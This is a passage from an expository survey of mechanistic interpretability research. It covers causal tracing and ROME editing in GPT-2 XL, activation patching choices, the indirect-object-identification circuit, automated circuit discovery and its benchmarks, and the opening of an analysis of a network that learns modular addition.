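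Chawla and colleagues trained some networks on two games at once. In one experiment, the second game was a variant of Othello in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Directions from a probe trained on ordinary Othello could edit the network's representation of the variant's board almost as well as directions from a probe trained on the variant, so the two games share much of one board representation. In another experiment, the second game had the same rules as Othello but scrambled names for the squares. The probe directions for the two games had an average similarity of only 0.03, where 1 means identical. Applying a single rotation to each layer's directions raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions rotated in the same way.

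The network may update a shared board using local rules rather than one general procedure. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from earlier work that follows a very local rule. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent.

Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts the neuron's activation. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They then ablated neurons whose rules matched one pattern that makes a move legal, such as a particular diagonal. Outside the central squares, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with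 that pattern, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. The rules are therefore specific to particular patterns, but the move kept at least 1% of its original probability in most positions, so other mechanisms must contribute.

The two accounts are compatible. Many local rules can write to and read from one board representation, and the edits work because later layers use it. But Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often computes the legal moves before the layer where the probe first reads the whole board correctly. Edits still changed its predictions in this half of the game, so the network may combine the board with simpler shortcuts, which become easier to use as the board fills up.

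These results come mostly from networks trained on millions of random games. Li and colleagues also trained one on about 112,000 championship games. Its top prediction was illegal 5.2% of the time, and even nonlinear probes got at least 9.4% of squares wrong. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports later work by Vafa and colleagues on a championship-trained network. It could accept a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same position. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid.

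## Finding where a language model stores a fact

The language model GPT-2 XL completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", so its 1.5 billion weights must hold this fact in some form. Meng, Bau and colleagues searched for it among the model's 48 layers in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run and measures the effect on the output. Unlike the edits to Othello-GPT, it needs no probe, because the other run supplies the new value.

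### Three runs of one prompt

Causal tracing uses three runs:

- In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save all its activations.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer. The model loses track of which landmark the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" collapses.
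- In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one clean state, such as the residual stream at the last token of "Needle" after layer 15. The later layers then run as usual.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored state carries information that later layers can use to produce the answer. Repeating the third run for every token and layer maps where these states occur.

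The measures come from causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that does not. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied it to gender bias in language models, and Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, propose it as a common framework for interpretability research. In causal tracing, the cause is the subject and the mediator is one internal state. Let P(subject, state) be the probability of the right answer when each of the two is either clean or noisy. Then

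total effect = P(clean, clean) − P(noisy, noisy)

indirect effect = P(noisy, clean) − P(noisy, noisy)

direct effect = P(clean, noisy) − P(noisy, noisy)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run for a similar Space Needle prompt, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.401, the indirect effect through that state would be 0.400. If a clean subject also gave 0.301 while the state stayed noisy, the direct effect would be 0.300. The two effects would add up to 0.700 instead of 0.922, because in this example each route contributes more when the other is intact.

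Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15 on the subject's last token. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, since the model computes its prediction from them. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered at most 1.6.

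The researchers then restored a state but held the outputs of the later feed-forward blocks at that token at their noisy values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Fixing the outputs of the attention blocks instead did not produce this difference between layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers detect the subject and add facts about it to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt.

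### Rewriting one weight matrix

To test this account, they built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a single matrix W, the second matrix of one feed-forward block. ROME treats W as a memory. The neuron activations for "Space Needle" are the key k, and the vector Wk that the block adds to the stream is the value stored under that key. (These keys and values are unrelated to those in attention.) Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

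1. Average the neuron activations at the subject's last token over texts with different random openings. This gives the key k\*.
2. Search for an output vector v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" while barely changing how it continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Replace W with

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C describes how keys vary and overlap in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by the fraction (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*) of the change made for k\*. If the fraction is 0, the value for k is unchanged. The formula includes C to keep unintended changes to other memories small for typical text.

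Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts. After the edits, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one on nearly all the original prompts and on 96.4% of paraphrases. For related subjects whose answer should not change, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary training on the new fact reached 87.9% on paraphrases but only 40.4% on related subjects. ROME's edits worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, which seemed to confirm the tracing. But the edits work in only one direction. Changing the Space Needle's location in the model does not change its answer to a prompt that names the city and asks for its landmark.

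### Tracing as a guide to editing

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing and editing only on averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues compared them fact by fact, using 652 facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J gets right. For many of these, the tracing effect peaked well outside the layers that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit. ROME still achieved, on average, 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6, its default, and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

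Tracing was a poor guide to where a fact could best be edited. The correlation between how strongly tracing placed a fact at a layer and how well edits to that fact worked there was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Scores this close to the maximum leave little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other measures of success, other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. It helped most when the edit had to produce the right answer from a noisy subject, a task that closely resembles the tracing experiment. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers add to the residual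 stream, so a fact can be changed in many places besides the ones that normally supply it.

These results show that tracing is a poor way to choose which layer to edit. They also weaken the argument that a successful edit confirms where a fact was stored. They do not contradict the finding that the answer depends on information in the states at the subject's last token, and ROME works better at that token than at others.

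Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, strengthen the case against using edits as evidence of where a model stores something. Earlier work had used probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads as the place where it represents truthfulness. Simple edits to these heads made answers more truthful, while the same edits to random heads did little. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the edits directly for truthful answers, editing 16 random heads often worked as well as editing the chosen ones. Editing a single head was enough for five of the 24 heads they tried at random. The same objection applies to ROME, which also optimises its new value for the desired answer. The Othello edits are less open to it, because the researchers optimised them to change the probe's reading of the board and then checked which moves the model predicted.

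In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) give examples of both problems in GPT-2 XL. Tracing placed the Space Needle's location at layer 18 for one wording and at layer 14 for another. They also edited the model to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. Before the edit, tokens related to South Africa first appeared among the model's top ten candidates at layer 39. After an edit at layer 17, "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24, so the model probably retrieved the new fact differently from the old one.

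### Choices that change the result of patching

Causal tracing puts clean activations into a corrupted run. This is called denoising, and it tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run and tests whether the state is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show why the two tests can give different results, using the example of an output that depends on two components, A and B.

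| What the output requires | Restore only A in the corrupted run | Corrupt only A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | Answer stays wrong | Answer breaks |
| Either A or B | Answer returns | Answer stays right |

Denoising misses A in the first case, and noising misses it in the second. Both cases occur in transformers, since some heads depend on an earlier head's output and others have backups.

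The results also depend on how the input is corrupted. Instead of adding noise, researchers can swap the subject for a similar one, for example by patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". This singles out the components that respond to the choice of landmark and ignores those that behave the same way for both prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the GPT-2 XL experiment with swapped subjects. The peak around layer 16 was two to five times higher with noise than with swaps, where it hardly stood out. They suspect that noise puts the model into states it never encountered in training. In a task where a smaller model chooses between two names, certain heads normally gave 58% of their attention to the right name, but with noise they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other. In some arithmetic tasks,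 however, swaps gave the sharper peaks.

Meng and colleagues also restored the feed-forward outputs of several neighbouring layers at once. Zhang and Nanda found that this made the peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. Patching one layer at a time showed only a weak peak.

To ablate a component, researchers choose whether to replace its output with zero, its average output, or its output on another prompt. Results from the last method, called resample ablation, vary with the prompt used, so researchers average over several. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists another option, a constant chosen to harm the model's predictions as little as possible. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), studies often do not state such choices.

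The last choice is how to measure the effect. With two possible answers, raising the logit difference from −1 to +1 raises the right answer's probability from 27% to 73%. The same increase from −6 to −4 raises the probability only from 0.2% to 1.8%. Probability also hides components that work against the right answer, because a probability already near zero cannot fall much further. Both papers therefore recommend the logit difference, though Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it can improve just because a patch lowers the wrong answer's logit.

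In GPT-2 XL, the choice of measure affects one of the main findings. With noise and probability, the feed-forward effects at the subject's last token added up to 1.74 times those at its middle tokens. With the logit difference, the ratio was 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect.

### Later components that compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how later layers make up for an ablated one when a 7-billion-parameter model recalls facts. They compared each layer's direct effect, which is what its output adds straight to the answer's logit, with the drop in that logit after they ablated the layer. For most layers the drop was smaller than the direct effect, although ablation should lower the logit by at least that much. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer after they ablated attention layer 18. Late feed-forward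 blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single attention heads on ordinary text, across several model families and sizes. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. Perhaps 30% of the repair comes from the rescaling step before the logits, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the other contributions larger. Zeroing one such head sometimes raised the correct token's logit. The amount of repair varies so much from token to token that researchers cannot correct for it with a fixed factor.

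### Factual recall in newer models

The importance of early and middle feed-forward blocks varies between transformers. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced facts in 17 models. These blocks mattered more in GPT and LLaMA models, but in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs had the larger effect. When the researchers instead kept those attention outputs corrupted, the effect hardly fell, which seemed to contradict the first result. They then set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens still related to the subject. Attention again mattered more in the Qwen-based models.

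*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recall as the sum of several mechanisms, which would mean that a fact has no single location for tracing to find. At the end of the prompt, researchers can separate information about the relation, such as "is in downtown", from information about the subject and transplant the relation information into another prompt. A small set of attention heads carries information about the task to the position where the model produces its answer.

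### Side effects of knowledge editing

A single ROME edit can ruin a model. When Benz and colleagues used ROME to change China's continent to Antarctica in GPT-2 XL, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold. This can happen when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. In these cases the denominator in ROME's formula was off by a factor of about a thousand, which made the change to the weights far too large.

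Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) offer a more general explanation in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. If an edit shifts activations by c along a direction where their typical size is s, the relative change is |c|/s. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the typical size along the strongest direction is over 100 million times that along the weakest, so a shift that is negligible along the strongest direction can be far larger than the typical size along the weakest. This alone does not prove harm, since the weak directions may carry nothing important. But in their experiments, methods that edit weights consistently damaged core abilities. Storing new facts as text and looking them up when needed did better in every condition they tested.

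Unlearning, which aims to make a model forget a subject such as dangerous biology, also damages its knowledge of related subjects. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods and found that accuracy fell most on questions close to the target subject and less on more distant ones. The pattern depended more on the method than on the model.

Newer methods limit some of this damage. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier methods deteriorated significantly over 4,000 successive edits, while its own method largely preserved the model's general abilities. With the method in *FisherEdit* (2026), perplexity rose only from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000. The competing methods AlphaEdit and RECT caused noticeable drops on tests of coding and science.

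## The circuit GPT-2 uses to choose between two names

Causal tracing shows where a model holds the information it needs for an answer, but not the steps from the prompt to the answer. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to describe all these steps for one task in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. One of their test sentences was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the second clause, so researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI.

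The sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names. Over 100,000 of them, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong name by 3.56 on average. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. A simple algorithm solves the task:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that appears twice.
3. Output the name that is left.

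Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together do roughly this, and they sorted them into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At "went", record that the token before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and send a similar signal |
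| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", pick up this signal and steer the name movers away from the subject, "John" |
| Name-mover heads | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name-mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover heads | 8 | Raise the logit of "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

### Path patching

Activation patching changes a head's output for every later part of the model, so it cannot show whether one head affects another directly or through a third. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which tests the connection between a sender head and a receiver. The receiver can be another head's query, key or value, or the residual stream just before the logits. The method also needs a second sentence with the same structure but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went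 to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". It has five steps:

1. Run the model on both sentences and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original sentence again, but give the sender its output from the second sentence. Hold all other heads at their saved outputs from the original sentence, and let the feed-forward blocks recompute theirs.
3. Record the value that the receiver would now have.
4. Run the original sentence once more with this value in the receiver, and let everything after it run normally.
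5. Measure how much the logit difference has changed.

The other heads stay fixed in step 2, so the change can reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the feed-forward blocks in between.

Wang and colleagues began at the logits and worked backwards. Three heads in the later layers raised the logit difference most, and on average they gave 59% of their attention to the right name. To test whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated from the weights what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads lowered the logit of the name they attended to. The researchers speculate that these negative name movers protect the model from the large training penalty for a confident mistake.

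Next, they took the name movers' queries as the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads. Patching all four made the name movers attend less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". These heads could be passing on which name to avoid, or which position. To separate the two signals, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, in which the repeated name or its position was different. The resulting logit difference was approximately

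2.31 × p + 0.99 × t

Here p is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. The token signal t is 1 if correct, 0 if it refers to an unrelated name and −1 if it refers to the wrong person. The position signal affects the model's choice more than the token signal does. When both signals are reversed, the model prefers "John" about as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary".

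The position signal comes from the duplicate-token heads and the induction heads. Induction heads normally continue repeated text, and Wang and colleagues confirmed that two of them do this on sequences of random tokens repeated twice. At the second "John", an induction head would normally help to predict "went", the word that followed the first "John". In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads instead use its output to identify where the first "John" was. A head's usual behaviour therefore doesn't fully show what it contributes to a particular task.

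If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues put an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, GPT-2 Small ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

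The analysis covered only attention heads and left the feed-forward blocks intact. Ablating any one of these blocks except the first did little harm, but ablating all the blocks after the first together made the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore depend on computation that the analysis doesn't explain.

### Backup heads and three tests of a circuit

Wang and colleagues ablated a head by replacing its output with its average output over sentences that used the same template but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps what all the sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next.

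When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads made up for the loss. They labelled the eight with the largest effects backup name movers. Four of these closely resemble the name movers. The rest are more varied, and one mostly attends to the first "John" and copies it. The negative name movers also changed, and one of them began to favour the right answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to compensate because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. But McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

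Backup heads make it hard to say when a circuit contains everything relevant, and the paper proposes three tests. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference. F(C) is that difference when every head outside the circuit is ablated, and C \ K is the circuit without the heads in a set K.

Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform like the model, with a small |F(M) − F(C)|. Here it was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56.

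A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical sub-circuits and either one is enough to produce the answer. One of them alone would be perfectly faithful. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to further damage. For every set K of heads in the circuit,

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small. If C contains only one of the two sub-circuits and K is that sub-circuit, the circuit fails while the model carries on with the other, so the score is large.

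The third test, minimality, checks for unnecessary heads. For each head v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other heads for which removing v as well makes a large difference:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

The set K is needed because a backup head may matter only after the heads it replaces are removed. Every head in the circuit passed, although some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

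Completeness was harder to satisfy. The scores were small when the researchers removed random sets of heads or entire classes. But when they searched for the worst set one head at a time, they found sets with scores of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

Faithfulness alone is a poor guide to a circuit's quality. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, came within about 0.1 of the model's performance, closer than the full circuit did, but removing heads at random was enough to show that it was incomplete.

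### Automated circuit discovery

Finding the IOI circuit took a long series of manual experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the search for connections with an algorithm called ACDC (*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2023). ACDC represents the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks. An edge connects two nodes if the later one reads the earlier one's output from the residual stream. For GPT-2 Small, this graph has about 32,000 edges.

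ACDC starts at the output and works towards the input. At each node, it takes the incoming edges one at a time and replaces the activation on that edge with its value from a corrupted prompt. It then compares the model's output probabilities with the original ones using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If G is the full model and H is what remains of the graph, ACDC permanently deletes the edge when

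D(G ‖ H without the edge) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

The threshold τ determines the size of the circuit, since a higher value lets ACDC delete more edges.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. The algorithm kept 68 edges, all from a circuit that other researchers had found by hand, and recovered all five of that circuit's component types. On other tasks, the results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts and output measure. In one case, the order in which ACDC tested the edges also affected the result.

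ACDC also has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating all the effects from gradients. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges. Let L be the measured output, such as the logit difference, and let e be the activation on an edge. Then

L(after patching) ≈ L(clean) + (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e_clean

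This first-order approximation assumes that the output keeps changing at the rate it has at the clean activation. If patching changes an activation from 2 to 5 and the gradient is −0.4, the estimated effect is 3 × (−0.4) = −1.2. For a single pair of prompts, estimating the effects of all edges takes one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass to compute the gradients. That is three passes through GPT-2 Small instead of about 32,000. Researchers then keep the edges with the largest estimated effects, positive or negative.

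Attribution patching's estimates can be poor. In a small model that completes descriptions of Python functions, they explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. On two of three tasks, the method still did better than ACDC at recovering the circuits that researchers had found by hand. Syed and colleagues recommend using it to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

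The errors arise because the effect of a change is often nonlinear, which also makes a plain gradient misleading in a heat map. One remedy, also used for heat maps, is to average the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, as EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) does. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead proposes a second-order correction, which adds a term for the curvature.

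*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces another method, which needs no patching or gradients. It records activations on many inputs and uses sparse regression to predict the activations of later components from those of a few earlier ones. On test models with known circuits, it matched the accuracy of EAP-IG in less time. It finds statistical dependencies, so a causal test is still needed to show whether a connection affects the model's behaviour.

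All these methods return a list of components or edges, and people still do most of the explaining. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for language model agents that try to explain these components and edges.

### The ablation method changes the score

The 87% score for the IOI circuit depends on how Wang and colleagues performed the ablation. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with reasonable alternatives. They ablated edges instead of whole heads, used activations from single prompts instead of averages, or ablated heads at every token position instead of only outside the positions the circuit specifies. The share of the logit difference that the circuit recovered varied with the combination, from above 100% to below 0%,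 where the circuit gave the wrong name the higher logit. The version that best matched the proposed circuit, with specific edges at specific positions, gave a median well above 100%.

The circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (50% + 200%) ÷ 2, or 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives lower scores for the IOI circuit too. Averaging first also hides large differences between prompts, so the circuit can match the model on average while differing from it on many individual sentences.

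Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method partly defines the task. Setting heads to zero also removes the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit tested this way has to include whatever produces it. Replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences keeps that information, so the circuit only has to choose the right name. They showed this on tiny transformers built to carry out known programs, where three discovery algorithms, including ACDC, had seemed to miss some of the correct edges. Those edges carried information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt, so they mattered only under zero ablation. The algorithms had used activations from other prompts instead. When the researchers defined the correct circuit in the same way, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

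A fair comparison of discovery methods therefore has to fix the ablation. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, did this in a benchmark with four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Components outside the circuit receive their activations from a specified alternative prompt. If m is the logit difference, N the full model and ∅ the model with everything ablated, faithfulness is

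f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

The benchmark measures f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and computes two scores. The circuit-model distance is the average gap between f and 1 across these sizes, so lower is better. The other score is the average of f, which is higher for methods that find the components that help performance. The table gives some of the distances.

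| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

EAP-IG did best on average over all tasks and both scores. UGS, which uses gradient descent to learn which edges it can remove together, was competitive but needs too much memory for larger models. Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons: they ran it on fewer examples because it is so slow, and it measures each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when many edges are missing at once. In a later competition on the benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects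 worked particularly well (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025).

### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

A circuit can be faithful and still reveal little about its task if the model needs the same components for everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examines this on six tasks in five models. It ranks components by EAP-IG score on each of 1,000 examples per task, and defines the task's circuit as the components that rank in the top 10% on at least half of the examples.

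Circuits made of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks were consistent. In the median case, 88.6% of an example's components belonged to the task's circuit. But these circuits were hardly specific to their tasks, since ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific but inconsistent. Only 3.9% of an example's neurons belonged to the task's circuit, but ablating that circuit lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's. The exception was IOI, where ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

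Much of the overlap between tasks comes from feed-forward blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, they made up 14 of the 17 components that all six circuits shared. Zero ablation might exaggerate the overlap, because it also removes general information that every task needs, but replacing activations with their averages instead led to the same conclusions. The choice of discovery method mattered more. The circuits that EAP-IG and a related method, RelP, found for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56% on average.

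### Different circuits with the same mechanism

Two circuits with few edges in common can carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. After a sequence like "A B C D … A B C", the model has to predict "D". They ran ACDC separately on words from four frequency ranges, from rare to common, and on a mixture of them. Three runs for each condition in each model produced 75 circuits.

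In the largest model, circuits for different conditions shared on average 37% of their combined edges, close to the 39% shared by repeated runs on the same condition. The low overlap therefore doesn't show that the model copies rare and common words differently. When the edges that ACDC found for only one condition were added to the core shared by all five, accuracy rose almost as much on the other conditions (73 percentage points) as on that one (76).

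In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Heads with the attention pattern typical of induction heads were concentrated in the core shared by all five conditions. The researchers also replaced the residual stream at the last position of a prompt with the one from a prompt in another frequency range. The four larger models then gave the answer that matched the transplanted state at least 94% of the time.

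Redundancy can explain why the circuits differ. If either of two edges can do the same job, ACDC can delete the first one it tests but must then keep the second, and small differences between inputs can change which edge it keeps. In the largest model, however, the circuits found on rarer words generalized better, reaching 92% accuracy on more common words, while those found on more common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger.

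The usual way of scoring circuits can hide such differences because it keeps every outgoing edge of each selected component, including edges the algorithm deleted. In the largest model, this raised the shared core's accuracy by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

The same tests can detect real differences between mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue: copy a token from the prompt or give a memorised answer. In six models where direct ablations had confirmed that the rules used different components, the rules' circuits differed in both structure and function.

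How much the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit varies between sentence templates depends on the level of detail examined. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues in which different templates produced different families of circuits. A name-mover head kept its general role across templates, but the internal signals it carried could be entirely different.

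## A small network for modular addition, explained in full

The explanation of the IOI circuit leaves out most of what the feed-forward blocks do. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) set out to explain a whole network, a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. The result of addition modulo 113 is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The prompt has the form "a b =", and at the "=" sign the network outputs a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. The network has a residual stream of 128 numbers, four attention heads and 512 neurons.

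The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. It soon memorised these pairs, getting all of them right but doing badly on the rest. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Training included weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Without it or a similar constraint, the jump did not happen.

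### Addition as rotation

The trained network turns each number into an angle. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The number a then becomes the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)) on a circle. Adding 113 to a number adds k full turns and leads back to the same point, so the angles wrap around just as the remainders do. The network finds the answer in four steps:

1. The token vectors supply cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) for a few values of k.
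2. The attention and feed-forward blocks combine these into the angle of the sum:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so this step needs only a weighted sum.
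4. The logit of c is a weighted sum of these cosines over the different values of k.

The cosine is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, that is, when c is the correct answer.

Modulo 5 is small enough to check by hand. With k = 1, each step is 72 degrees, so 3 becomes 216 degrees and 4 becomes 288 degrees. Their sum is 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees, the angle of 2. The identity in step 2 gives the same result: (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.81, the cosine of 144 degrees. The table shows step 3 for k = 1 and k = 2, and their sum.

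| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

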